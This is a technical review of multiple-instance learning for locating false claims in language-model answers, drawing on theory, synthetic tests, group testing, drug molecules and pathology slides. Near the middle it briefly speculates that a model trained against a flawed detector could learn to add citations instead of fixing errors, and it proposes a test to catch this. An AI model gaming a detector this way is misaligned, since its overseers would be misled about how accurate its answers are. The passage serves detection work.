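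Blum and Kalai's result covers a very wide range of rules. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that every problem known to be efficiently PAC-learnable also has an efficient learner that tolerates one-sided noise, although no one had proved that this must always be so. The result's most demanding assumption is independence, which is unrealistic for text. The sentences of a biography share a subject, and a language model that confuses two engineers with the same surname will get several facts wrong at once.

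Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, relaxed this assumption by letting each bag draw its instances from its own distribution. They describe their results as the first positive ones for learning instance labels since Blum and Kalai's. They also proved results about ranking instances, which surprisingly imply that standard supervised methods can rank both instances and bags effectively. Tests on 55 datasets supported this implication.

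The 100-claim example suggests why ranking is easier than classification. Suppose a model learns from copied answer labels and correctly estimates how often each kind of claim gets a positive label. It would score false claims at 1 and true ones at 0.86. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random false claim above a random true one, would be 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it would flag every claim. An editor could use these scores to choose which sentence to check first, but not to decide whether a sentence needs checking.

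### Dependent claims

Sabato and Tishby allow instances in a bag to depend on each other in any way, but they guarantee only that a learner can classify bags. Their main result concerns the number of labeled bags it needs. This number depends on the VC dimension of the rules under consideration, which is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. If the rules for single instances have VC dimension d and a bag holds at most r instances, the VC dimension for bags is at most

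max{16, 2d log₂(2er)}.

With d = 50, this gives about 576 labels for ten-claim answers and 909 for 100-claim answers, so answers ten times as long need roughly 1.6 times as many labels.

The proof relies on claim labels determining answer labels. A set of m answers with r claims each therefore cannot be labeled in more ways than its rm claims can, and Sauer's lemma limits that number to (erm/d)ᵈ. Labeling m answers in every possible way would take 2ᵐ labelings, which soon exceeds the limit as m grows, and raising r delays this only slightly. The argument works for any known rule that turns claim labels into an answer label, so it also covers graders who tolerate a few errors.

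This helps with judging whole answers but not much with judging individual claims. Low error on answers can also be easier to achieve when answers are longer. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, about 99.8% of 300-claim answers contain a false claim, so a model that labels every answer "false" is about 99.8% accurate.

Sabato and Tishby also give an efficient algorithm that builds a bag classifier from any learner that handles one-sided errors on single instances. The algorithm learns "improperly", meaning that its final classifier need not be one rule applied to each instance and combined with a logical "or". It can therefore label an answer correctly without providing a usable score for each claim. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, also give efficient algorithms for labeling future bags when the instances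 within a bag are not identically distributed. If the bag label is an average, their bounds do not depend on bag size, but these guarantees are again about bags rather than single instances.

### When the information is there but hard to extract

Even if the labels determine the right rule, finding it may take too long. Sabato and Tishby describe a 1998 result by Auer and colleagues about axis-parallel rectangles, which are rules that classify an instance as positive if each of its features lies within a certain range. If an algorithm could always learn such a rectangle from arbitrary bags in time polynomial in the bag size and the number of features, it could also learn DNF formulas, which are "or" combinations of "and" conditions. Such an algorithm can exist only if RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem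 whose solutions are easy to check.

The result rules out only methods that must return a rectangle. Auer and colleagues showed that a successful method allowed to return another kind of classifier would also solve a different problem, which was still open when Sabato and Tishby wrote.

Applebaum, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and Giri (2024), in *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression*, studied bags whose numerical label equals the value of one unknown instance, as if a grader rated an answer by a single sentence without saying which. They found that if the bags are drawn at random, a model with low error on the sampled bags very probably also has low error on the underlying instances. But finding such a model can be intractable, because even when each bag has two instances and some linear rule fits perfectly, it is NP-hard to find a linear rule whose loss is below a certain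 constant.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and real data may be easier. But they show that a general guarantee of locating the false claim would need assumptions about the data as well as a good algorithm.

### Does learning about answers teach a model about claims?

Jang and Kwon tried to determine which pooling rules can learn instance labels. They assume that a method already learns to classify bags, and ask when the same training also teaches it to classify instances. They call the expected loss of a rule its "risk". For dependent instances, their central condition is

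lowest bag risk = Σ αᵢ · (lowest risk for instance i),

where the weights αᵢ sum to one. They also require the prediction for an instance to depend only on that instance's own features. From these conditions they derive the following verdicts on whether each rule can learn instance labels:

| Pooling rule | Independent instances | Dependent instances |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or max of instance scores | yes | no |
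| Mean or max of embeddings | no | no |
| Attention | no | no |
| Additive | no | no |
| Conjunctive | yes | yes |

Attention and additive pooling fail because they weight each embedding before classifying it. Since the weight depends on the whole bag, information about other instances enters the prediction. Conjunctive pooling classifies each embedding first and then applies the weight.

These proofs do not settle whether a model can locate false claims, because they use two meanings of "instance label". Jang and Kwon's definitions pair each instance with its bag's label and measure instance risk against that label. But they switch to the instance's own label in their proof that pooling instance scores works for independent instances.

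Suppose each claim takes the label of its answer (the bag). In the 100-claim example, a true claim appears in a positive answer 86% of the time, so the lowest-risk rule would call it false. The central condition also fails for every pooling rule, including conjunctive pooling. The claims together determine the answer's label, so the lowest possible bag risk is zero, but a true claim alone does not determine that label, so the weighted average of the instance risks is above zero.

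Now suppose the label is the instance's own. If a model can express the correct rule, all the lowest risks are zero and the condition is satisfied. But the condition is also satisfied in Sabato and Tishby's example, where every bag is positive and no method can learn which instances are responsible. Satisfying the condition therefore does not guarantee that a method learns instance labels.

The verdict on max pooling needs a similar qualification, because Jang and Kwon's tests of dependent instances use bag labels such as "contains both a 3 and a 5", which a maximum over separate scores cannot represent. Under the standard assumption, a maximum represents the bag label exactly, even when the instances depend on each other.

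Jang and Kwon's objection to weighting embeddings still has some merit. In attention pooling, the classifier is trained only on mixtures of embeddings, so training doesn't ensure that its output for a single claim is meaningful. This is a good reason to prefer conjunctive pooling, but it doesn't prove that conjunctive pooling finds the right claim.

The ban on outside information is also too strict for text. Jang and Kwon prove that a method cannot learn instance labels if it extracts features with a recurrent neural network, because each feature then carries information about earlier instances. A language model's hidden states carry such information too. But a detector without context could not judge many claims, such as "she retired in 1946", which is neither true nor false until the reader knows who "she" is.

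*LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to a method for tissue slides. During training, it gives the slide's label to the 5% of patches with the most attention, later up to 20%. This may be reasonable for a slide with a large tumor. But at the 2% error rate, a positive 100-claim answer would contain about 2.3 false claims on average. If the top five claims were labeled false, more than half of those labels would be wrong on average. If the top 20 were labeled false, at least 88% would be wrong on average.

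### A consistency theorem and its condition

The 2026 theorem by Jia and colleagues is more directly relevant because it concerns each instance's own label. It applies to softmax-weighted-sum pooling, which gives higher-scoring claims more weight, and allows any dependence between claims. Its main condition is that true claims must not appear in positive answers arbitrarily more often than in clean ones. Formally, there must be a constant M such that, for every set S of true claims with some chance of appearing,

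P(positive answer with a claim from S) ≤ M · P(clean answer with a claim from S).

The theorem then guarantees that, when the temperature α is small enough, only the correct scores, 1 for every false claim and 0 for every true one, minimize the expected loss, except possibly on claims that have no chance of appearing. A companion theorem shows that if the expected loss of a sequence of models approaches this minimum, their claim scores approach the correct ones.

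The proof has two steps. If a false claim scores below 1, raising its score to 1 always reduces the loss, because it raises the score of positive answers and the claim never appears in a clean one. If a true claim scores above 0, lowering its score to 0 reduces the loss on clean answers but may increase it on positive ones. The constant M limits how often the loss increases, and a small temperature limits the size of the increase.

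In the Kolbe biography, the correct scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.02 at temperature 0.2 and 0.74 at temperature 1. If the model also gave the true retirement claim a score of 1, the loss on this answer would fall by only 0.01 at temperature 0.2, but by 0.43 at temperature 1. Training at the higher temperature therefore pushes the model much harder to score a true claim as false.

Under these conditions, minimizing the loss amounts to treating a claim as false unless it also appears in clean answers. This is why the theorem can cover false claims that always appear together, which elimination alone could not settle. When the condition fails and a true claim never appears in a clean answer, the first step of the proof applies equally to that claim, so the loss favors scoring it as false with full confidence.

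How small the temperature must be depends on M and on N, the number of claims in the longest answer. The proof uses a number u that solves u·eᵘ = (N − 1)/e, and it requires

α < 1/(2(u + 1)) and −ln(α(2u + 1)) + M ln(1 − αu) > 0.

For independent claims with a 2% error rate in 100-claim answers, M is about 6.5, and the two inequalities hold for temperatures below roughly 0.056. They never hold at temperatures of 0.5 or more, whatever the answer length. Jia and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, so this proof does not explain their results. The inequalities are sufficient but not necessary, so a higher temperature might still work on particular data. At very low temperatures, the rule, like max pooling, neglects all but one false claim in an answer.

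Even at a low enough temperature, the theorem describes only the ideal solution, which training may not reach.

### What if nearly every sentence is unique?

Sentences in real answers rarely recur word for word. The condition can still hold, because it concerns the probability of a sentence appearing in each kind of answer, not how often it appears in the training data. But the training data may not show that it holds. If a true sentence appears only once, in a positive answer, it is indistinguishable in the data from a claim that never appears in clean answers. A model that could memorize sentences could fit the labels perfectly by scoring the true sentence as false.

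The model must therefore represent a true sentence from a positive answer similarly to true sentences from clean answers, so that the clean answers lower its score too. In effect, the condition must hold for kinds of sentences as the model represents them.

Those kinds must also separate true sentences from false ones. If the features capture only that a sentence gives a retirement date, "retired in 1946" and "retired in 1964" have the same features. The theorem assumes that each instance has one correct label, and this category has no single correct label, even though the condition seems easy to satisfy because such sentences appear in many clean answers. At the other extreme, features that identify the exact sentence separate the two dates but give the learner nothing to generalize from.

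Useful features would have to reflect something that false claims share across subjects, such as a conflict with a source or signs that the language model was guessing. Only experiments can show whether a language model's hidden states contain such features.

Subject matter can mislead a learner even when the learner has good features. A language model may make at least one mistake in nearly every answer about obscure engineers. True sentences about those engineers would then appear almost only in positive answers, and M would have to be very large. The learner could reduce its loss by treating obscurity as evidence of falsehood, which would help it classify answers but lead it to mark true claims as false. Correcting this would require training data with error-free answers about obscure engineers, perhaps short ones.

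### How long should an answer be?

Answer length affects how much information a label carries. If each of n independent claims is false with probability p, then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that the answer is positive, meaning that it contains at least one false claim. A label carries the most information, one bit, when positive and negative are equally likely. When answers are so long that nearly all of them are positive, the label is predictable and carries little information.

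The table assumes an error rate of 2%. The third column shows the average information needed to determine which claims in one answer are false. The last column shows how many completely true answers would get at least one flag from a detector that wrongly flags each true claim with 1% probability, independently of the others.

| Claims per answer | Positive answers | Needed to identify the false claims | Information in one label | True answers flagged |
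|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.4 bits | 0.69 bits | 10% |
| 34 | 50% | 4.8 bits | 1.00 bit | 29% |
| 100 | 87% | 14.1 bits | 0.56 bits | 63% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 42.4 bits | 0.02 bits | 95% |

A label is most informative when the answer contains roughly 0.69/p claims, where p is the fraction of claims that are wrong. That is about 34 claims when p is 2%. For o3, which got 12.7% of its claims wrong according to OpenAI's chart, it would be about five claims if errors were independent.

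This calculation assumes that every label takes the same effort to collect. That may be reasonable when a label comes from an automatic test or a user complaint. If a person has to check every claim before judging the answer, the effort grows with the answer's length, and the information gained per claim checked falls from 0.07 bits in ten-claim answers to 0.006 bits in 100-claim answers. Recording a verdict on each claim would give 0.14 bits per claim for nearly the same work.

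Length also changes what counts as a good detector. To raise false alarms on only 5% of completely true 100-claim answers, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 true claims. Yet an editor might be happy with the 1% detector. If it also caught every false claim, it would produce on average two correct flags and one false alarm per 100-claim answer. The editor would check about three claims instead of 100, even though the detector would be poor at deciding which answers are completely true.

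### Group testing and dependence

The same mathematics appears in *group testing*, which studies how to find a few infected samples by testing pools of mixed samples. An answer corresponds to a pool, and a false claim in the answer corresponds to an infected sample. The field goes back to a 1940s proposal to screen US Army recruits for syphilis by testing pooled blood.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 distinct claims are false. Identifying the false ones takes about 1,414 bits of information, which requires at least 1,414 labels on 34-claim answers, or about 2,500 labels on 100-claim answers. Both are well below the 10,000 checks needed to test each claim separately. But each claim would have to appear in about five of the shorter answers, or 25 of the longer ones, and the combinations of claims would have to be well chosen.

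A laboratory can arrange this because it chooses which samples to mix. The claims in an answer are instead generated by a language model, and most sentences appear only once. If each of the 10,000 claims appeared in only one answer, with 100 claims per answer, there would be only 100 labels, carrying about 56 bits in total. Features shared between claims would have to make up for the lack of repetition.

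A grader willing to judge parts of an answer could recover some of the laboratory's advantage. If a 100-claim answer contains exactly one false claim, the grader can find it with at most seven further judgements by repeatedly dividing the suspect part in half. This works only if the parts can be judged separately, and someone still has to check the text for each judgement.

Dependence between claims can make localization easier or harder. Suppose 2% of claims are still false, but errors come in blocks of five because one confusion about a person produces five false statements. Only 33% of 100-claim answers are positive, compared with 87% under independence. The label carries 0.92 bits, and five times as many answers are negative, which establishes that all their claims are true. The most informative answer length rises to about 170 claims.

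Dependence between true and false claims makes them harder to tell apart using answer labels. Suppose a language model always introduces an invented court case with the same accurate sentence about the court, and never uses that sentence elsewhere. The sentence then appears only in answers labeled as containing a false claim, so the labels can't be used to establish that it is true, even if the answers are short.

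## Tests on synthetic data where the guilty item is known

Researchers who build their own bags know which instance made each one positive. *milearn* (2025), a paper on a software package for multiple-instance learning, points out that they can therefore check directly whether a model finds the right instance. Researchers can also plant a misleading pattern, like the accurate sentence that always accompanied an invented court case, and see whether a model relies on it.

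### The marker test

Raff and Holt call their tests "algorithmic unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on software. Each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Most instances are background, with numbers centered on 0. A positive bag also contains one to four positive instances, whose numbers are either centered on 1 or centered on 0 with three times the usual variance.

The test uses a marker, a harmless instance whose numbers are all close to −10. During training, every negative bag contains a marker and no positive bag does. At test time, the positive bags contain the marker instead. Two rules therefore fit the training data, "positive if it contains a positive instance" and "positive if the marker is missing". The marker rule is easier to learn but violates the standard assumption, under which a harmless instance doesn't affect the label.

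A model fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing. It has then learned something that tends to rank negative test bags above positive ones.

### Two tests with a stricter rule

The other two tests use a threshold-based rule. A positive bag must contain two kinds of instance, A and B, while every negative bag contains only one of them.

The pair test adds the same marker as before. The frequency test has no marker, but a model can partly solve it by counting. In training, a negative bag has one or two instances of a single kind, while a positive bag has one or two of each, so a total of three or more usually means the bag is positive. At test time, negative bags contain 35 to 40 instances of one kind, so a model that only counts gets them wrong.

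Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 bags. The support vector machines were slower to train, so each was trained on 1,000 bags, or 200 for the two slowest. Every test used 10,000 new bags. The table shows the test AUROC for ten of the 14 methods.

| Method | Marker test | Pair test | Frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of instance scores) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
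| CausalMIL (infers instance labels) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net (combined embeddings) | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL (instances exchange information) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| mi-SVM | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.054 |
| MI-SVM | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.518 |
| SIL (copies the bag label to every instance) | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.180 |

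On the marker test, MI-Net, attention pooling, TransMIL and the graph network had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing, so they scored every negative test bag above every positive one. This shows that the marker outweighed the positive instances, though the models may have learned to recognize those too. The Hopfield network, which Raff and Holt also list as a failure, had a training AUROC of only 0.495, so it had not learned either rule.

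mi-Net passes because adding an instance to a bag can raise the maximum score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The marker therefore cannot count against a positive label. Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, trace the failures to an unconstrained layer that comes after pooling. Such a layer can start from "positive" and treat the marker as strong evidence for "negative".

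The results on the stricter tests are harder to interpret. mi-Net's failure on them is expected, because a maximum over separate scores cannot represent "both A and B". Attention pooling relied completely on the marker in the marker test but ignored it in the pair test. Raff and Holt consider any model that fails the marker test invalid for the stricter rule too, whatever its other scores.

They also warn that the tests "are not certificates of correctness". SIL passed the marker test even though it ignores the standard assumption by treating every instance in a positive bag as positive. MI-SVM technically passed all three tests, but its score of 0.518 on the last was close to guessing. Because all these scores are for whole bags, a model could pass without locating any positive instances.

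### A newer model built to obey the standard assumption

Dhrubo and colleagues designed a model whose structure enforces the standard assumption. They report the best results so far for a model that obeys it, on standard benchmarks and medical images. An encoder turns each instance into a long vector vᵢ, and the model adds these up to get s = Σvᵢ. It then compares the sum with K learned "concept" vectors, each representing something that makes a bag positive:

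h(s) = max cₖᵀs, taken over all k from 1 to K.

The bag is positive if h(s) exceeds a cut-off. Training pushes the encoder to represent different things with nearly orthogonal vectors, whose dot products are close to zero. A marker then adds almost nothing to any cₖᵀs, so it cannot cancel a positive instance. But this holds only on average, and small leftover products could add up in a bag with hundreds of instances.

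### What the same failure could look like in text

None of these experiments used text, so the following is an inference. If nearly all the true answers in a training set cite a source and nearly all the false ones do not, a detector could learn to label answers without citations as false and learn nothing about the claims.

With attention pooling and a linear classifier, the total evidence for a positive label might start at 2, which gives an answer score of 0.88, and change only when a citation appears. If a sentence with a citation gets an attention weight of 0.8 and a classifier output of −5, it adds −4 to the total, and the score falls to 0.12. A true but uncited biography of Kolbe would therefore score 0.88, and one with the false viaduct claim and a citation would score 0.12.

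No claim in the uncited biography contributed to making it look false, so an editor who asked which claim was responsible would get no useful answer. An attention map would still highlight some claims, because its weights must sum to one. Hedges such as "records suggest" could have the same effect as citations.

Conjunctive pooling, which Raff and Holt did not test, could fail in a similar way if its weights sum to one. The model could give every ordinary claim a score of 0.9, and give any citation a score of 0.05 and nearly all the weight. The answer score would then be low whenever a citation was present and 0.9 otherwise. This failure would at least be visible in the claim scores, because the model would flag every claim.

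Max pooling is safe only if each claim's features describe that claim alone. A language model's hidden state at a token near the end of an answer can encode that no citation has appeared so far. A high score on that token alone would make the answer positive, so a classifier that takes the maximum over token scores could still learn the wrong rule.

Raff and Holt mention that attackers have evaded antivirus software by adding harmless content to malicious files. A language model trained to satisfy a flawed detector might similarly learn to add citations instead of removing errors. Developers could check for this by repeating the marker test with text. They would add a stock phrase to every true answer in training, move it to the false answers for testing, and see whether the AUROC falls sharply.

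### Scoring single digits

Jang and Kwon measured instance scores directly. They made bags of ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave each bag one of four labels. Label 1 meant the bag contained both a 3 and a 5, label 2 a 1 but no 7, and label 3 both a 1 and a 7. All other bags got label 0. The table shows average AUROC over ten training runs.

| Method | Bags | Instances |
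|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Loss-Attention | 0.957 | 0.795 |
| SA-AbMILP | 0.955 | 0.546 |
| Attention pooling | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |

The four methods that did best on whole bags were also the four worst on single digits. TransMIL ranked first on bags but was barely better than chance on single digits, so choosing a model by bag accuracy would have selected the one that located the digits worst.

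TransMIL and SA-AbMILP both mix information across instances before making a prediction. This may explain their low instance scores, since each image's features then also describe the others. Conjunctive pooling scores each image from its own features. Its macro-F1, which averages the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the classes, still fell from 0.79 on bags to 0.64 on instances. It was therefore better at ranking digits than at deciding which ones to flag.

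Making the attention weights more even also helped additive pooling. When Jang and Kwon raised the temperature of the weights from 0.5 to 2, its instance AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.85, while its bag AUROC stayed at about 0.92.

These experiments are consistent with Jang and Kwon's theorems about conjunctive pooling, but they do not fix the problems in the proofs. They also depart from the standard assumption, because label 2 depends partly on the absence of a 7, which no single image in the bag can show.

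Jang and Kwon also tested where a model should use context. They trained conjunctive pooling on synthetic web-traffic records with known anomalies, both with and without a recurrent network, which carries information from one time point to the next. They then measured how well the model ranked the anomalous time points, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Without the recurrent network, the model scored 0.676. Using the network only for the attention weights raised the score to 0.714, but using it only for the instance scores lowered it to 0.523.

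For text, this suggests using context to decide which claims matter, but judging each claim by itself. A claim such as "she retired in 1946" would first have to be rewritten as "Ines Kolbe retired in 1946" so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the benefit would carry over from web traffic to prose.

### Training attention to show evidence on both sides

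Chraki and colleagues tested their second set of attention weights, which should show the evidence against a label, on two digit tasks. In *Four Bags*, the label records whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, so an 8 supports the label "both" and counts against "neither". In *Adjacent Pairs*, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 supports a positive label only if the bag also contains a 3.

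Write u for the ordinary attention scores before they become weights, u′ for the second set, and F(u) for the classifier's outputs for all the labels. Training minimizes

L = L_class + α · L_diff + λ · L_close.

L_class is the usual loss on the bag's label. L_diff is a cross-entropy loss on F(u) − F(u′), and it is small when the ordinary attention supports the correct label much more strongly than the second set does. L_close penalizes the distance between u and u′, so the second set has to weaken that support with small changes. In the Kolbe biography, the second set would ideally move attention from the viaduct claim to a claim that makes the answer look true.

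Chraki and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the digits that support a label rank above the others. A second measure averages this area with the corresponding area for digits that count against the label. All values are percentages, and the bag columns show AUROC.

| Method | Adjacent Pairs: bags | Supporting digits | Both kinds | Four Bags: bags | Supporting digits | Both kinds |
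|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, read from the weights | 85.7 | 76.9 | 61.5 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Attention pooling, one digit at a time | 85.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 99.1 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| TransMIL | 94.6 | 81.5 | 61.7 | 99.5 | 81.6 | 51.9 |
| Counterfactual attention | 94.1 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 99.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The gains for both kinds of digit are large partly because the comparison is weak. For ordinary attention pooling, the researchers took the lowest weights as the strongest evidence against a label, although a low weight may only mean that a digit is irrelevant. A simpler remedy, shown in the second row, is to run the trained model on each digit alone and see what it predicts. On Four Bags, this nearly matched the new method without any change to training.

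An editor looking for the false claim in a flagged answer needs the supporting evidence. The new method was nine points better at finding that evidence on Adjacent Pairs, though results varied by about six points between runs. It did not improve on Four Bags. The method keeps an unconstrained classifier after pooling, so it could presumably still learn the missing-marker rule. Chraki and colleagues did not run the unit tests.

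### Learning from about 100 labeled bags

Möllers, Sextro and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning*, used synthetic data for training instead of testing. They trained one model on about five million small artificial datasets, each with its own labeling rule. Given some labeled bags from a new task, the model predicts the labels of the unlabeled bags without further training.

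The model keeps a summary of each bag and updates it six times. In each round, the summary first takes in information from the bag's own instances, then from the summaries and labels of other bags, so what it keeps from an instance can depend on the task. In an ablation with a smaller version, using only one round reduced the average AUROC on 12 benchmarks from 83.3% to 65.5%.

The full in-context model averaged 84.2% on these benchmarks, most of which had about 100 bags. The best conventional method, ACMIL, averaged 83.8%. The methods differed much more on individual tasks. When a positive bag contained more digits from one group than from another, the in-context model reached 87.0%, against 74.6% for attention pooling. But when a positive bag contained one or two copies of a target digit, it reached only 74.4%, against 85.4% for attention pooling and 87.7% for ACMIL.

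The in-context model was weakest on the target-digit task, which is the closer match to finding a false claim. Training a smaller version only on data designed for such tasks barely helped, at 74.9%. Möllers and colleagues report no scores for individual instances, so their results don't show whether the model can locate the guilty item.

### How prose differs from digits and random numbers

In most of these datasets, researchers draw each bag's instances separately. But the sentences of an answer depend on each other, and an error may become apparent only when several are read together. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) studied a simple form of this problem in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*. Each of their positive bags has 15 to 45 instances, including three neighboring ones that are each slightly unusual. Because they know exactly how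 the data were generated, they can calculate the best possible AUROC.

Even with 10,000 training bags, max, mean and attention pooling stayed at least 0.04 below that optimum. TransMIL, which is meant to use context, was at least 0.03 below. The researchers could set TransMIL's parameters by hand so that it nearly matched the optimum, so training had failed to find a solution the model could represent. The best method, which smooths information between neighbors, came within 0.014 of the optimum.

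When the evidence is spread across more instances, mean pooling can classify whole bags well. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) uses a version of this task with 12 weakly unusual instances, none of which is a "smoking gun", to explain why mean pooling does well on brain scans. An answer with a dozen slightly doubtful sentences might be similar, in that a detector could correctly flag the answer without being able to identify which sentence is false.

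Synthetic instances also tend to be easy to recognize. A handwritten 3 looks like a 3 in any bag, and Raff and Holt's marker is far from all other instances, but the sentence "Kolbe retired in 1946" reads the same whether it is true or false.

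## Evidence from drug molecules and pathology slides

Multiple-instance learning began with work on drug molecules, and one of its main uses today is detecting cancer in tissue scans. Pathologists have outlined the tumors on some scans, so researchers can check whether a model that makes the correct diagnosis also locates the tumor.

### Which shape smells of musk?

A drug works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule. Some of its chemical bonds can rotate, so the same drug molecule takes many shapes, and usually only one or a few of them fit. In *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) compare finding the right shape to a locksmith's task of working out what kind of key opens a supply room when the staff hand over whole key chains and won't say which key works.

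Dietterich and colleagues tried to predict which molecules smell of musk, since chemists had already reported many musk compounds and similar compounds without the smell. Human experts had judged the smell, and their judgements varied, so the researchers kept only compounds that appeared in at least two publications and on which all the publications agreed. Their first data set had 92 molecules (47 musks) with 476 shapes, about five per molecule. The second had 102 molecules (39 musks) with 6,598 shapes, about 65 per molecule. The two sets shared 72 molecules.

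They described each shape with 166 numbers. Of these, 162 were distances from a central point to the molecule's surface along fixed rays, and four gave the position of an oxygen atom. Their rule was an axis-parallel rectangle, which sets limits on some or all of these numbers and classifies a shape as active if its numbers fall within every limit.

An invented example with two rays shows how their best method finds the rectangle. Distances are in angstroms.

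| Molecule | Musk? | Shapes (ray 1, ray 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (3.0, 7.0) and (5.0, 2.0) |
| B | yes | (3.2, 6.8) and (8.0, 4.0) |
| C | yes | (2.9, 7.1) and (6.0, 9.0) |
| D | no | (3.1, 4.0) and (6.0, 7.0) |

1. Start from one shape of one musk, say the first shape of A. Then repeatedly add the shape of another musk that enlarges the rectangle least. After each addition, check whether a different shape of an earlier musk would now make the rectangle smaller. The result runs from 2.9 to 3.2 on ray 1 and from 6.8 to 7.1 on ray 2.
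2. Select the rays that exclude the most non-musk shapes by a clear margin, and stop when no non-musk shape is left inside. Ray 2 excludes the first shape of D and ray 1 excludes the second, so the method keeps both.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 using only the selected rays, until the choices stop changing.
4. Widen the limits somewhat. Otherwise a new musk with the shape (3.3, 7.0) would fall just outside.

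The finished rectangle also gives an answer about localization, because it contains the first shape of each musk and not the second.

For the real data, the table shows the percentage of molecules each method classified correctly in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests every molecule on a model trained without it.

| Method | Takes account of bags? | About 5 shapes each | About 65 shapes each |
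|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a rectangle | yes | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| Shrinking a rectangle | yes | 91.3 | 80.4 |
| Shrinking a rectangle | no | 90.2 | 75.5 |
| Neural network | no | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| Decision tree | no | 68.5 | 58.8 |

The decision tree and the neural network treated every shape of a musk as a positive example. In the first data set, the tree mistook 24 of the 45 non-musks for musks, since one wrongly flagged shape makes the whole molecule positive. In the second, the tree was less accurate than always answering "not musk", which would have been right 61.8% of the time.

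Ignoring the bags explains only part of the tree's poor results, because rectangles also suit this task better than trees do. The two shrinking methods are a closer comparison, since both start with a rectangle around all the musk shapes and tighten it. Only one of them tries to keep at least one shape of every musk inside, and it classified one more molecule correctly in the first data set and five more in the second. The benefit of accounting for bags may therefore grow with the number of instances per bag, though the data sets are too small to be sure.

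None of these figures measures whether a method picked the right shape. Nobody knew what the binding site for musk looked like, so there was nothing to compare the chosen shapes with. Dietterich and colleagues therefore made an artificial data set in which 40 of the 166 features mattered. The growing method found 38 of the 40, along with 18 that did not matter, while the other methods that selected features found between 18 and 24. This tested only feature selection, and Dietterich and colleagues reported no similar score for shapes.

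The evidence for the real musks is indirect. Most of the learned limits applied to the end of the molecule opposite the oxygen atom, which earlier chemical studies had also linked to the smell. But the method's choice of shapes was less stable than its choice of features. In nine of the ten cross-validation runs on the first data set, it changed the chosen shape for six to ten of about 42 musks after its first round.

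### One diagnosis for thousands of patches

A digital scan of a tissue slide is too large for most image models to process at once, so researchers cut it into small square patches. The slide is the bag, the patches are the instances, and the diagnosis is the label. One of the breast cancer collections Wu and colleagues used had about 2,200 patches per case.

Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, showed that this works on a large scale. They trained a multiple-instance system on 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, using only the reported diagnoses as labels. It reached an AUROC above 0.98 for prostate cancer, a common skin cancer, and breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They concluded that pathologists could skip 65% to 75% of slides without missing any cancers.

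This saving does not depend on localization, because the pathologist still reads every suspicious slide in full and saves time only on the slides the system clears. A text detector could save an editor time in the same way, but only if many answers are entirely true, and longer answers are less likely to be.

Later systems usually compute the patch features in advance with a pretrained network and train only the part that combines them. CLAM (2021), for example, combines them with attention pooling. At first, the pretrained network was often trained on everyday photographs. Current systems can instead use a pathology *foundation model*, a large network trained on tissue images and reused for many tasks. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of features on CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. The table shows AUROC for whole slides.

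| Method | Features learned from photographs | Features from the foundation model GigaPath |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.676 | 0.679 |
| TransMIL | 0.625 | 0.629 |
| Attention pooling | 0.621 | 0.943 |
| CLAM | 0.755 | 0.976 |
| LadderMIL (Wu and colleagues) | 0.865 | 0.988 |

CLAM went from mediocre to very accurate without any new labels, because the new features already separated kinds of tissue much better. Max pooling and TransMIL barely improved with the same features.

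### Does a good classifier find the tumor?

Keshvarikhojasteh (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Multiple Instance Learning Reliability For WSIs Classification*, compared the patch scores of many models with experts' outlines. The table shows results for CAMELYON16 and for CATCH, a set of 350 slides of skin tumors in dogs, where the task was to name the tumor type. All the models used features learned from photographs. The slide columns show AUROC, and the patch columns show the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when patches inside the outlines rank above those outside.

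| Model, and what serves as the patch score | CAMELYON16: slides | Patches | CATCH: slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTFD, attention weights | 0.893 | 0.606 | 0.995 | 0.914 |
| CLAM, attention weights | 0.860 | 0.589 | 0.987 | 0.914 |
| Attention pooling, attention weights | 0.847 | 0.585 | 0.987 | 0.910 |
| Maximum of embeddings, selected patches | 0.798 | 0.225 | 0.998 | 0.654 |
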